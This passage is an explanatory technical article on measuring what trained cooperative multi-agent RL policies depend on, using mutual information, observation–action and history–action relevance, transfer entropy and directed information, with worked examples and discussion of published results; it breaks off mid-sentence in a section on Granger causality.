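# Measuring what learned multi-agent policies depend on: directed information, transfer entropy and observation–action relevance

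## What could a trained agent's action depend on, and how does information theory measure it?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In its cooperative form, all agents receive the same reward, and researchers usually judge a trained team by its return, the total reward it collects over an episode. Researchers can also estimate observation–action relevance, transfer entropy and directed information from recordings of the agents' behavior. These quantities help show what an agent's actions depend on, which might be what it sees now, what it saw earlier, or what its teammates have been doing. All three are based on mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence from information theory.

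The return cannot show what an agent's actions depend on, because very different behaviour can earn the same score. One team may react to what it sees, another may rely on memory, and a third may follow a fixed routine that happens to suit the task. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) comes close to showing all three in one small game. In its Prediction Game, four agents each see the previous actions of two neighbours, pick an action, and guess what the other agents are picking. The team earns reward for correct guesses. Agents with memory reached an average return of 9.97 and agents without memory 9.59. "Blind" agents, which received no observations, still reached 8.94 with memory and 9.23 without it. The agents had settled on fixed patterns of action that were easy for their teammates to learn. When scripted partners replaced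 two of the four learners, the average return of all four kinds of team dropped to between 4.04 and 4.80.

Something similar happens in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a standard benchmark in which a team of combat units fights a computer-controlled enemy. Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) note in *JaxMARL* that on many SMAC maps, a policy can win a non-trivial share of games given only the time step and the agent's identity number. This works because the maps contain little randomness, so *SMACv2* (2022) added randomly generated scenarios.

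### Agents with partial views

The standard model of a team whose members each see only part of the situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, use a version that one can write as a tuple:

$$\langle \mathcal{N}, \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^i\}, P, R, \{\mathcal{O}^i\}, Z, \mu, \gamma \rangle$$

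Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of agents, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of environment states, and $\mu$ is the probability distribution of the starting state. At step $t$ the environment is in state $s_t$, and each agent $i$ picks an action $a_t^i$ from its set $\mathcal{A}^i$. Together these actions form the joint action $\mathbf{a}_t$. The team receives the reward $R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$, and the environment moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$. Each agent then receives an observation $o_{t+1}^i$ from its set $\mathcal{O}^i$. The function $Z$ gives the probabilities of these observations, given the new state and the joint action just taken. The team's objective is the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

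In this model, each agent receives only its own observation, not the state. An agent's action at step $t$ can affect another agent at step $t+1$ at the earliest, through the other agent's next observation.

An agent's history, $\tau_t^i$, is the list of its observations and actions up to step $t$. Its choice of $a_t^i$ can therefore depend on $\tau_{t-1}^i$ and the new observation $o_t^i$. Many researchers leave actions out of the history. Amato (2024) points out in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that observations alone are enough for deterministic policies but may not be for stochastic ones. A trajectory is the record of every agent's observations and actions over an episode.

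A policy is the rule that sets an agent's probability of choosing each action, and in the work discussed here a neural network learns it. With a feed-forward policy, the action depends only on the current observation and fresh random noise. A recurrent policy also has a hidden state, a vector that the network computes at each step from the vector's previous value and the new input. This state summarizes the history, so it can lose information from the history but cannot add any.

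The value of memory depends on the task. Amato warns that memoryless policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, though they do well where the current observation contains most of the relevant information. There are also far fewer memoryless policies. With two possible observations, two actions and five steps, an agent has 4 deterministic policies that use only the current observation. By Amato's way of counting, it has $2^{31}$, more than two billion, that can use the whole observation history. So agents may well learn a memoryless policy when a good one exists, even if the task's designers didn't intend it.

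The field's notation tends to hide the distinction. For instance, *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models its problem as a Dec-POMDP but writes each policy as a function of the current observation alone.

Decentralised execution means that each agent chooses its action from its own history and observation alone, with its own random noise. In symbols, the joint policy is a product:

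$$\pi(\mathbf{a}_t \mid \boldsymbol{\tau}_{t-1}, \mathbf{o}_t) = \prod_{i} \pi^i(a_t^i \mid \tau_{t-1}^i, o_t^i)$$

Under this strong restriction, the agents' actions are independent draws once all their histories and observations are fixed. Their actions can still be closely related across episodes, because their observations often reflect the same events and their policies were trained together.

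Training need not be decentralised. The two methods relevant here both extend proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy in small, capped steps using a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) applied independent PPO (IPPO) to SMAC. In IPPO, each agent's critic receives only that agent's local information. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) defines multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) so that the critic may also receive global information that the agent lacks. The critic is not used after training, so both methods produce teams that execute in a decentralised way. This holds even when all agents share one set of network weights, as is common, because each agent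 still feeds the network only its own inputs.

Five families of test environment come up repeatedly in this work, and Rutherford and colleagues provide fast versions of all of them:

- MPE, the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, is a flat world with simple physics in which agents move around, communicate and deal with fixed landmarks.
- SMAX is a simplified remake of SMAC in which each agent controls one combat unit with a limited range of sight.
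- Overcooked puts two cooks in a small kitchen, where they must share out the work of cooking and delivering soup; the original version shows both cooks everything, and a later one, Overcooked V2, hides some information.
- Hanabi is a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and may exchange only a limited number of hints.
- MaBrax splits the joints of one simulated robot among several agents, each of which observes only its local part of the body.

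### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory starts from uncertainty. The entropy of a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$ is

$$\mathbb{H}(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

and with logarithms to base 2 its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and an even choice among four actions 2 bits. An action with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has 0.469 bits, and an action that never varies has none. (Published estimates often use natural logarithms, which give the answer in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the largest possible entropy of a ten-way choice is 2.30 nats or 3.32 bits.)

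Conditional entropy, $\mathbb{H}(Y \mid X)$, is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains on average for someone who knows $X$. One works out the entropy of $Y$ separately for each value of $X$ and averages the results, weighting each by how often that value occurs. Mutual information is the reduction:

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{H}(Y) - \mathbb{H}(Y \mid X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

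Swapping $X$ and $Y$ leaves the sum unchanged, so mutual information has no direction. It also cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. If an agent follows a fixed timetable, its action at any given time step has zero entropy, and therefore zero mutual information with any other variable.

The right-hand side compares the actual joint distribution with the one that would hold if $X$ and $Y$ were independent. It is a divergence, a general measure of the difference between two distributions. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* proves that a divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Mutual information is therefore zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

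That independence holds in the situations the team encounters, but it may not hold in others. For example, suppose an agent presses a button whenever a lamp is on. If the lamp is on in every episode, the lamp and the button share zero bits of information, even though switching the lamp off would stop the agent from pressing.

Conditional mutual information is the same reduction in uncertainty for someone who already knows a third variable $Z$:

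$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = \mathbb{H}(Y \mid Z) - \mathbb{H}(Y \mid X, Z)$$

It too is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$. If one writes out the entropies, the term $\mathbb{H}(Y \mid Z)$ cancels and the chain rule follows:

$$I(X,Z;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y \mid Z)$$

The information that $X$ and $Z$ jointly carry about $Y$ is the information $Z$ carries alone plus the information $X$ adds. If $Y$ is an agent's action, $Z$ its current observation and $X$ its history, the first term is the information the observation carries about the action, and the second is the information only the history can add. These terms are in substance the measures called observation–action relevance and history–action relevance.

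One might expect that knowing more always leaves less for $X$ to tell. It can go either way, and the lamp shows both cases. Suppose the lamp is on or off with equal probability and never changes during an episode, and that the agent presses the button when it is on. The remembered lamp and the action share 1 bit. Given the current lamp they share nothing, because the memory repeats what the agent can see. (The network might in fact compute the press from its memory and disregard the current observation altogether. The recorded trajectories would be the same.)

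Now suppose the lamp switches on or off at random between two steps, and the agent presses the button exactly when the lamp has changed. The lamp's earlier state alone doesn't help predict the action, because the agent presses with probability one half either way, so the mutual information between memory and action is 0. The earlier and current states together determine the action, so memory and action share 1 bit given the current observation.

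Real behaviour can mix the two effects, and they can cancel, so $I(X;Y \mid Z) = I(X;Y)$ does not imply that $Z$ is irrelevant.

### A sender and a receiver

We can compare most of the measures built from these parts using one small example. A sender sees a bit $B$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and sends it to a receiver without error. The receiver waits until step 2, then chooses an action $A$, also 0 or 1. The team earns its reward if $A = B$, which happens with probability 0.9. The receiver's mistakes come from its own random noise, which is independent of the bit and the sender.

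Because the bit is fair, the action is 0 or 1 equally often and has an entropy of 1 bit. For someone who knows the bit, the action has probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, which leaves 0.469 bits. So

$$I(B;A) = 1 - 0.469 = 0.531 \text{ bits}$$

The sum over joint probabilities gives the same answer. Each of the two matching combinations has probability 0.45 and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.05, whereas each of the four would have probability 0.25 under independence. The sum is therefore $0.9 \log_2 1.8 + 0.1 \log_2 0.2 = 0.531$. A receiver that is right nine times out of ten removes only a little over half of the uncertainty, so a published value that looks low may still come from an accurate receiver.

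The example has two versions, which differ only in when the message arrives. The message takes one step to travel, so version B needs a step 0 in which the sender can send it.

| | Sender sees and sends the bit | Receiver observes at step 1 | Receiver observes at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | step 1 | nothing | the bit |
| Version B | step 0 | the bit | nothing |

In version A, a feed-forward receiver is enough, because it observes the bit when it acts. In version B, a feed-forward receiver would match the bit only half the time, so a success rate of 0.9 requires a recurrent policy that carries the bit from step 1 to step 2. The return is the same in both versions, and so is the mutual information between $B$ and $A$, at 0.531 bits. To tell the two receivers apart, we have to measure how much information the action shares with the receiver's observation at step 2, and how much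 the receiver's history adds.

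## Does an agent act on what it sees now or on what it remembers?

In 2026, Tessera and colleagues gave names to the two quantities that tell these receivers apart. Observation–action relevance (OAR) is the mutual information between an agent's current observation and its action. History–action relevance (HAR) is what the agent's history adds about the action for someone who already knows the current observation:

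$$\text{OAR} = I(O_t; A_t) \qquad\qquad \text{HAR} = I(H_t; A_t \mid O_t)$$

The history $H_t$ is the hidden state for a recurrent policy and a window of the agent's most recent observations for a feed-forward policy. This window is three steps long by default in Tessera and colleagues' software.

In version A of the example, the receiver observes the bit at step 2 and acts on it, so OAR is 0.531 bits. It observed nothing earlier, so HAR is 0. In version B, the observation at step 2 is the same in every episode and cannot help predict the action, so OAR is 0. The hidden state holds the bit, so HAR is 0.531 bits.

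By the chain rule, OAR and HAR add up to the information that observation and history jointly carry about the action. Information that both carry counts towards OAR, and information available only from combining them counts towards HAR. In the lamp examples, the agent with the unchanging lamp therefore has an OAR of 1 bit and an HAR of 0, while the agent that responds to changes has an OAR of 0 and an HAR of 1 bit. The second agent still has to look at the lamp, so an agent can have a high HAR and still use what it sees.

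Whether an agent acts on what it sees or on what it remembers also depends on where we draw the line between its memory and its environment. In *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, Fox and Tishby (2015) distinguish reactive agents, which use only the latest observation, from retentive agents, which have a memory. They show that any retentive agent can be described as a reactive one if we treat its memory as external storage that it writes to and then observes. Similarly, if a cook leaves an onion on the counter as a reminder and later acts on seeing it, the cook would have a high OAR rather than a high HAR.

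### Why HAR takes the current observation as known

In their 2025 paper, Tessera and colleagues had measured memory with $I(H;A)$, which does not take the observation as known. The trouble is that a recurrent network's hidden state encodes the present as well as the past. If both receivers in the example are recurrent, $I(H;A)$ is the same for the one that needs its memory and the one that doesn't:

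| | OAR | HAR | $I(H;A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.531 bits | 0 | 0.531 bits |
| Version B | 0 | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |

We can work out exactly what $I(H;A)$ measures when the network computes its action probabilities from the hidden state alone. For someone who knows the hidden state, the observation then adds nothing about the action, so $I(O;A \mid H) = 0$. Applying the chain rule in both orders gives

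$$I(H;A) = I(O,H;A) = \text{OAR} + \text{HAR}$$

For such a policy, $I(H;A)$ can never be smaller than OAR, and only the excess over OAR belongs to memory.

On SMAX, Tessera and colleagues (2025) put $I(O;A)$ at about 22% and $I(H;A)$ at about 33% of the maximum of 2.30 nats. If both figures describe the same recurrent policy, HAR, the difference between them, was about 11% of the maximum, or 0.37 bits. On Hanabi they report 69% for $I(O;A)$ and 32% for $I(H;A)$, but $I(O;A)$ cannot exceed $I(H;A)$ in a single policy where the observation affects the action only through $H$. The two figures may come from different policies, or the observation may also have affected the action by another route, such as a filter that removes illegal moves. Otherwise at least one of the estimates is wrong.

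Taking the observation as known also means that HAR is the same whether we record the hidden state before or after the network processes that observation. The old state and the observation together determine the new state, and the action depends only on the new state and fresh noise. Using the full history gives the same HAR too, provided that it contains everything the network received.

### A policy without memory has an HAR of exactly zero

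A feed-forward policy draws its action from $\pi(a \mid o)$ using fresh random noise. For every history $h$ that can accompany an observation $o$, we therefore have

$$p(a \mid o, h) = \pi(a \mid o)$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $h$, so averaging over histories gives $p(a \mid o) = \pi(a \mid o)$. The two entropies $\mathbb{H}(A \mid O,H)$ and $\mathbb{H}(A \mid O)$ are therefore equal, and HAR, which is the difference between them, is zero.

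This holds in any environment, with any teammates, and however strongly the observations are correlated over time. If a researcher reports a positive HAR for a feed-forward agent, the measurement method must have produced it.

The proof requires a single fixed policy. Suppose one memoryless agent always goes left, another always goes right, both see the same things, and a researcher pools their recordings. If the history includes past actions, it reveals which agent is acting, and the pooled HAR is 1 bit. Pooling recordings from different stages of training can have the same effect. The proof also requires the researcher to use the whole observation. If an agent acts on an exact temperature but the researcher rounds it to the nearest degree, the trend in earlier readings can help predict the exact value and therefore the action.

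A recurrent agent can also have an HAR of zero if it doesn't use its memory or if the memory only repeats what the agent currently sees. A positive HAR doesn't show that memory improves the return; testing that requires a comparison with feed-forward agents.

### How much information does a task need?

The idea of measuring an agent's reliance on its input this way is much older than the names OAR and HAR. *Use-dependent Biases as Optimal Action under Information Bottleneck* (2024), a study of motor control, describes the mutual information between state and action as a measure of how finely the actions are tuned to the current state. Fox and Tishby treat $I(O;A)$, the same quantity as OAR, as the amount of information a reactive policy uses, and they balance keeping it low against how well the policy performs.

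A policy may use more information than its task requires. In 2006, Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues, in *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*, studied the least that any policy could manage with. Their "relevant information" is the smallest state–action information among all policies that reach a given level of success $u$:

$$I_{\text{rel}}(u) = \min_{\pi:\ \mathbb{E}[U] \ge u} I(S;A)$$

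If the same action is optimal in every state, relevant information is zero. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and only action 1 is optimal in the first, while actions 1 and 2 are equally good in the second. An agent that breaks ties at random has a state–action information of 0.311 bits, but it could do just as well with 0 bits by always choosing action 1.

Polani and colleagues also describe a quiz show with two doors. If one door hides 100,000 units and the other hides nothing, a contestant needs 1 bit of information to win every time. If the doors hide 100,000 and 99,999 units, always picking the better door still takes 1 bit, but a contestant with no information wins only half a unit less on average.

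The main example is similar. A colony of cells must grow to 100 cells before it can reproduce. At each step it commits some of its cells to growth, which doubles them with probability 0.4 and otherwise kills them. If half of the other cells die at each step, the best strategy succeeds with an average probability of 0.28 and uses 4.84 bits. A strategy that succeeds with probability 0.27 needs only 1.73 bits, and one that uses almost no information still reaches 0.20. A trained agent could therefore be using much of its information for refinements that hardly affect its score.

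For the sender and receiver, the relevant information at a success rate of 0.9 is 0.531 bits. Once we know the action, we are unsure about the bit only because the receiver may have made a mistake. With an error rate of at most 0.1, that uncertainty is at most 0.469 bits, so the action must remove at least 0.531 bits of uncertainty about the bit. Whatever the receiver knows about the bit comes from its observation or its history, so OAR and HAR must add up to at least 0.531 bits. In other tasks where success depends on matching something hidden, a good score likewise puts a lower limit on the sum of OAR and HAR, but not on either one alone.

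Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Hierarchical Behaviours*, studied how memory changes how much information an agent needs to take in. Their agent had to reach a goal in a small grid world. Without memory, an optimal policy needed at least 1.27 bits per step. When the agent could also use its previous action, the average over two steps fell to 1.2 bits, with 1.32 bits at the first step and 1.08 at the second. Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, extended relevant information from single decisions to whole sequences of future actions.

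*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* explains a bound on how much a policy can reduce the entropy of its environment. The policy can beat the best "blind" policy, which receives no input, by at most $I(X;A)$ bits, where $X$ is the environment's initial state. The bound doesn't apply directly to the return, because reward isn't the same as entropy reduction. But comparing an agent with a blind one is a good experiment, as the Prediction Game shows below.

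### State–action information during training

If trained agents rely on their input more than untrained ones, state–action information should rise as they learn. In *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025) measured it over 200,000 steps of training a feed-forward network with PPO to move a simulated robot arm to randomly placed targets. They sorted the distance to the target into 1,000 possible states and the movement commands into 343 possible actions, then counted how often each state–action pair occurred. State–action information rose from 0.84 to 2.83 bits, while the entropy of the actions fell from 8.37 to 6.68 bits. The average episode shrank from about 450 steps to about 4.

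Reid and colleagues interpret this as a nearly deterministic policy emerging. That seems too strong, since 6.68 − 2.83 leaves 3.85 bits of uncertainty about the action given the state, about as much as an even choice among 14 actions. Part of this uncertainty may come from calculating each value over all the training up to that point, which mixes the finished policy with earlier, worse ones. This also makes the timing hard to interpret. Episodes had already shrunk to about 10 steps by training step 25,000, but state–action information rose from 1.5 to 2.5 bits over the next 50,000 steps. The policy may have continued to grow more deterministic after it had mostly solved the task, or the newer data may have taken a while to outweigh the old.

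The detailed results come from one of four training runs, though the other three looked similar. The experiment used a single agent with a full view of its task, so we can't infer from it how much a team relies on observation versus memory.

In another test, the researchers froze the policy and added noise to its observations. The information between state and action fell by only 0.058 bits, while the information between action and next state fell by 0.668 bits. It seems that an agent's actions can remain closely tied to its observations even when noise makes those observations unreliable.

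### The Prediction Game

The Prediction Game tests this question in a team of four agents that try to guess one another's actions. At each step, every agent picks one of four actions and separately guesses what each of the other three will do. Only the guesses earn reward, so agents can succeed by making themselves easy to predict.

Tessera and colleagues trained recurrent and feed-forward teams with IPPO, using 10 random seeds and a separate network for each agent. These are the average returns of those teams and their blind counterparts, with 95% confidence intervals for the test with two scripted partners:

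| Team | Trained together | Two partners replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 (4.41 to 5.20) |
| Feed-forward | 9.59 | 4.04 (3.26 to 4.81) |
| Blind recurrent | 8.94 | 4.57 (4.18 to 4.95) |
| Blind feed-forward | 9.23 | 4.62 (4.25 to 4.99) |

The blind feed-forward agents always receive the same input, so their action probabilities never change, and OAR and HAR are both exactly zero. They could become predictable only by choosing the same action nearly every time. Their return was 9.23, so the game requires little information once every agent does this.

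For the agents that could see, Tessera and colleagues found that $I(O;A)$ and $I(H;A)$ were both low compared with a maximum of 8. That maximum is in bits, since each agent makes four choices per step, each from four options. If the estimates are in nats, like the paper's figures for SMAX, the right maximum is 5.55, and the values are not as low as they look. In recordings of 1,000 episodes, the agents also kept to particular patterns of action.

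The paper concludes that the agents had learned to ignore their observations, but the low values can't establish this on their own. In this game, an agent observes its neighbours' actions. If the neighbours never change their actions, the observation has no entropy, and $I(O;A)$ is zero even for an agent that would react at once to a change.

Replacing two partners with scripted ones supplied the missing variation. The scripted partners cycled through the four actions, starting from a random one in each episode. Some loss was unavoidable, because a learner has only a one in four chance of guessing such a partner's first action. But the confidence intervals overlapped, so there was no clear sign that agents that could see their neighbours did better than blind ones. This is much stronger evidence that observations were of little use to the agents. The agents that could see may still have reacted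 to their new partners, but badly, because they had rarely encountered such observations in training.

Tessera and colleagues then trained agents from scratch alongside two scripted partners. This time the recurrent agents learned to predict well, the feed-forward agents did worse, and the blind agents failed. Both information values were significantly higher than before.

A simplified case shows why memory helped. Suppose a partner repeats each action three times before moving to the next, as in 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, and a learner sees the partner's last action and predicts its next one. A feed-forward learner can't tell whether a change is due. Its best choice is to predict the same action again, which is right two times out of three. A recurrent learner can count the steps and be right every time after the first. Over many complete cycles, the predictions of the two learners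 give these values:

| Learner | Correct predictions | OAR | HAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 2 in 3 | 2 bits | 0 |
| Recurrent | all after the first | 1.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

The better learner has the lower OAR. Its $I(H;A)$ would be 2 bits, which overstates its reliance on memory, since memory adds only 0.92 bits.

Some of the rise in the experiment follows from the task itself, because a learner needs no information to predict a partner who never changes, but its predictions must vary with a partner who does. The result still supports the paper's main claim that these same kinds of network can learn to use their observations when the task requires it. The evidence for memory comes mainly from the recurrent agents' higher scores, because $I(H;A)$ can also rise when agents only make more use of what they see now.

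### When OAR and HAR are both low

If OAR and HAR are both low, almost nothing the agent sees or remembers helps predict its action. If the team still does well, it must be relying largely on behaviour fixed during training. Tessera and colleagues take this combination as a sign that the agents may be relying on conventions, arbitrary patterns of joint behaviour that work because the agents were trained together. The Prediction Game fits this description well.

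Relevant information is also zero when one action is best in every state. An agent that always takes that action will have an OAR and HAR of zero, but its behaviour isn't arbitrary and may work just as well with new partners.

The scores also depend on how much the actions vary. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) points out that state–action information equals action entropy for a deterministic policy. A low value then only means that the agent does much the same thing all the time. An untrained agent that acts purely at random also has an OAR and HAR of zero. One should therefore check the return and the action entropy before drawing conclusions from low scores.

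Conventions can also produce high scores. Suppose the agents in the Prediction Game all settle on playing 0, 1, 2, 3 in turn. A feed-forward agent can keep in step by adding one to its neighbour's last action, which gives an OAR of 2 bits. A blind recurrent agent can keep in step by counting, which gives an HAR of 2 bits. Both agents rely on an arbitrary agreement and would fall out of step with a partner who plays in a different order. Testing whether a team relies on a convention requires pairing its members with partners they didn't train with.

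## What do transfer entropy and directed information measure?

OAR and HAR relate an agent's action to its own observation and history, but they don't show which teammates, if any, the agent is responding to. An obvious way to look for such a response is lagged mutual information, $I(X_{t-1};Y_t)$, where $X_{t-1}$ is one agent's action and $Y_t$ is another agent's action one step later. The lag gives the measure a direction, since a later action can't affect an earlier one.

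Lagged mutual information also counts history that the two agents share. Suppose the environment gives two agents the same random starting value, 0 or 1, and both then alternate between 0 and 1 for the rest of the episode. The first agent's last action perfectly predicts the second agent's next one, so the lagged mutual information is 1 bit, even if neither agent can see the other. *Modes of Information Flow* (James, Masante Ayala et al., 2018) uses this pattern as its standard case of shared information. The convention of playing 0, 1, 2, 3 in turn in the Prediction Game would likewise give 2 bits between any two agents.

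### Transfer entropy

The second agent's own last action predicts its next one just as well, so the first agent's action adds nothing. This is the idea behind transfer entropy, which Schreiber introduced in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000). It takes the target's own past as known, then measures how much the source's past adds:

$$T_{X \to Y} = I(X_{t-l:t-1}; Y_t \mid Y_{t-k:t-1}) = \mathbb{H}(Y_t \mid Y_{t-k:t-1}) - \mathbb{H}(Y_t \mid Y_{t-k:t-1}, X_{t-l:t-1})$$

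Here $Y_{t-k:t-1}$ is the last $k$ values of the target $Y$, and $X_{t-l:t-1}$ is the last $l$ values of the source $X$. The first entropy is the uncertainty about the target's next value given its own recent past, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we also know the source's recent past. For the alternating agents, both entropies are zero with $k = 1$, so the transfer entropy is zero too.

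Schreiber tested transfer entropy on simulated rows of 100 sites in which each site affects only the next one along. At one coupling strength, the row settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps, and neighbouring sites had 1 bit of mutual information but zero transfer entropy. Transfer entropy against the direction of influence was consistent with zero at every coupling strength, whereas lagged mutual information was positive in both directions at some strengths. In another version of the system, transfer entropy detected an influence that lagged mutual information did not.

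Transfer entropy can be zero even when one agent responds to the other. One of the alternating agents could be choosing its action by watching the other, and the recordings would look the same as if it weren't.

### Directed information

James Massey had defined directed information ten years earlier, for communication channels with feedback, in which what the receiver gets can influence what the sender transmits next. Writing $X^t$ for all the values of $X$ from step 1 to step $t$, the definition is

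$$I(X^n \to Y^n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(X^t; Y_t \mid Y^{t-1}) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left[ \mathbb{H}(Y_t \mid Y^{t-1}) - \mathbb{H}(Y_t \mid Y^{t-1}, X^t) \right]$$

Massey modified a measure by Hans Marko, a German professor of communication. According to Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, Marko had already applied it to interacting agents by analysing the social behaviour of two monkeys. He called a relationship a dictatorship if one monkey's actions were harder to predict from the pair's past and carried more information about what the other would do next.

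Transfer entropy uses a fixed number of past steps, while directed information uses the whole past and adds up the result over time. As *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021) points out, this sum keeps growing with the length of the recording even if the relationship between the two processes never changes. Dividing it by the number of steps, $n$, gives an average per step.

The other difference is that Massey's sum includes $X_t$, the source's value at the same step as the target's. The chain rule separates out its contribution:

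$$I(X^t; Y_t \mid Y^{t-1}) = I(X^{t-1}; Y_t \mid Y^{t-1}) + I(X_t; Y_t \mid X^{t-1}, Y^{t-1})$$

The first term on the right is a transfer entropy that uses the full past of both processes, and the second is the simultaneous term. Adding up only the first term across time steps gives a time-summed transfer entropy. Directed action information (DAI), a measure for trained teams, also keeps only the first term but averages it over the episode.

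Whether to keep the simultaneous term depends on what $X$ and $Y$ are. If they are the actions of two agents in a Dec-POMDP, neither can affect the other within the same step, so a positive simultaneous term must come from something else, such as an event both agents have just seen. But if $X$ is an agent's observation and $Y$ is the same agent's action, the observation comes first, so the term belongs in the measure.

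The sender and receiver illustrate this second case. The directed information from the receiver's observations to its action is 0.531 bits in both versions. All of it is in the simultaneous term in version A, where the bit arrives at step 2, and in the past term in version B, where the bit arrives at step 1. The simultaneous and past terms equal OAR and HAR here, but not always, because information carried by both past and present observations counts towards the past term in this split and towards OAR in the split into OAR and HAR.

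### The two directions and the total

Directed information has a tidy relationship with ordinary mutual information, which Massey and his son Peter published in 2005 as a conservation law:

$$I(X^n; Y^n) = \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{n} I(X^t; Y_t \mid Y^{t-1})}_{\text{from } X \text{ to } Y} + \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{n} I(Y^{t-1}; X_t \mid X^{t-1})}_{\text{from } Y \text{ to } X}$$

The first sum is Massey's directed information. The second runs the other way and uses only earlier values of $Y$. To see why the law holds, imagine generating the two sequences one value at a time, with $X_t$ just before $Y_t$. Their joint probability is

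$$p(x^n, y^n) = \prod_{t} p(x_t \mid x^{t-1}, y^{t-1})\; p(y_t \mid y^{t-1}, x^t)$$

Mutual information compares this with the product $p(x^n)\,p(y^n)$, in which each value depends only on its own sequence's past. When we average the logarithm of the ratio, the factors for $Y$ give the directed information from $X$ to $Y$, and the factors for $X$ give the other term.

Only the first term includes simultaneous information, so the two terms treat the processes differently. Adding Massey's measure in both directions would count the simultaneous information twice. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (Amblard and Michel, 2012) gives a symmetrical version, in which mutual information is the sum of the transfer entropies in the two directions, each summed over time, and the simultaneous information.

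The law also implies that directed information cannot exceed mutual information. The two are equal only if $Y$'s past adds nothing to the prediction of $X$ from $X$'s own past. If two agents respond to each other, their total mutual information will usually overstate the dependence in either direction.

Suppose agent $X$ picks 0 or 1 at random at every step, and agent $Y$ copies $X$'s previous action but gets it wrong 10% of the time. $Y$'s first action is random.

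- From $X$ to $Y$, $Y$'s own past is no help in predicting its next action, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing $X$'s last action reduces this to 0.469 bits, so the transfer entropy is 0.531 bits.
- From $Y$ to $X$, $X$'s next action is a fresh random choice. It has 1 bit of uncertainty whether or not we know $Y$'s past, so the transfer entropy is 0.

The simultaneous term is also zero, since $X$'s current action is independent of $Y$'s past and current actions. Over 10 steps, $Y$ copies nine times, so the directed information from $X$ to $Y$ is 9 × 0.531 = 4.78 bits. The mutual information between the two complete sequences is also 4.78 bits, because no information flows from $Y$ to $X$.

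### How much of the past to include

In that case any choice of $k$ gives the right answer, because $Y$'s past doesn't help predict its future. The choice matters when the target has a memory. Suppose now that $Y$ repeats its own action from two steps earlier, with 10% errors, and $X$ copies $Y$'s previous action perfectly. $X$ is purely a follower and has no effect on $Y$. With $l = 1$, the transfer entropies are as follows:

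| Direction | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| From $X$ to $Y$ (no influence) | 0.531 bits | 0 |
| From $Y$ to $X$ (real copying) | 1 bit | 0.469 bits |

With $k = 1$, we know $Y$'s last action but not the one before it, which we need to predict $Y$'s next action. $X$'s last action is an exact record of that missing action, so $X$ seems to help predict $Y$. The false transfer is as large as the real transfer in the previous example. With $k = 2$, $Y$'s own past includes the missing action, and the false transfer disappears.

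The transfer entropy for the real copying also falls. $X$'s own past now predicts some of what $X$ will do next, because $Y$ is partly predictable and $X$ copies $Y$. $X$ still copies $Y$ as exactly as before, so a lower transfer entropy need not mean a weaker influence.

*Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (Lizier, Flecker and Williams, 2013) argues that the target's history length $k$ should in principle grow without limit, unless the last $k$ values already contain everything in the target's past that bears on its next value. It also reports that transfer entropy identifies moving patterns in cellular automata (grids of cells that update by a simple rule) as carriers of information, but only when $k$ is large. The source's history length $l$ matters too. Schreiber usually preferred $l = 1$ to save computation, but with that setting transfer entropy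 would be zero if $Y$ copied a random $X$ with a delay of two steps instead of one.

Long histories require a lot of data. If two agents each have ten possible actions and we record three steps of each, there are a million possible combined histories. *Information-theoretic analysis of the directional influence between cellular processes* (2017) notes that, for recordings from cells, the data requirement grows so quickly with $k$ and $l$ that large values are impractical. Researchers therefore tend to use short histories, which make false transfer likely when agents have memory.

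### Granger causality

Economists and neuroscientists had been asking a similar question for decades with regression. To test whether $X$ "Granger-causes" $Y$, one predicts $Y$ from its own past, then predicts it again from the past of both series, and compares the variances of the prediction errors:

$$F_{X \to Y} = \ln \frac{\text{error variance using } Y\text{'s past}}{\text{error variance using the past of both}}$$

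Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that if the variables are jointly Gaussian, meaning that they follow a joint normal distribution, then

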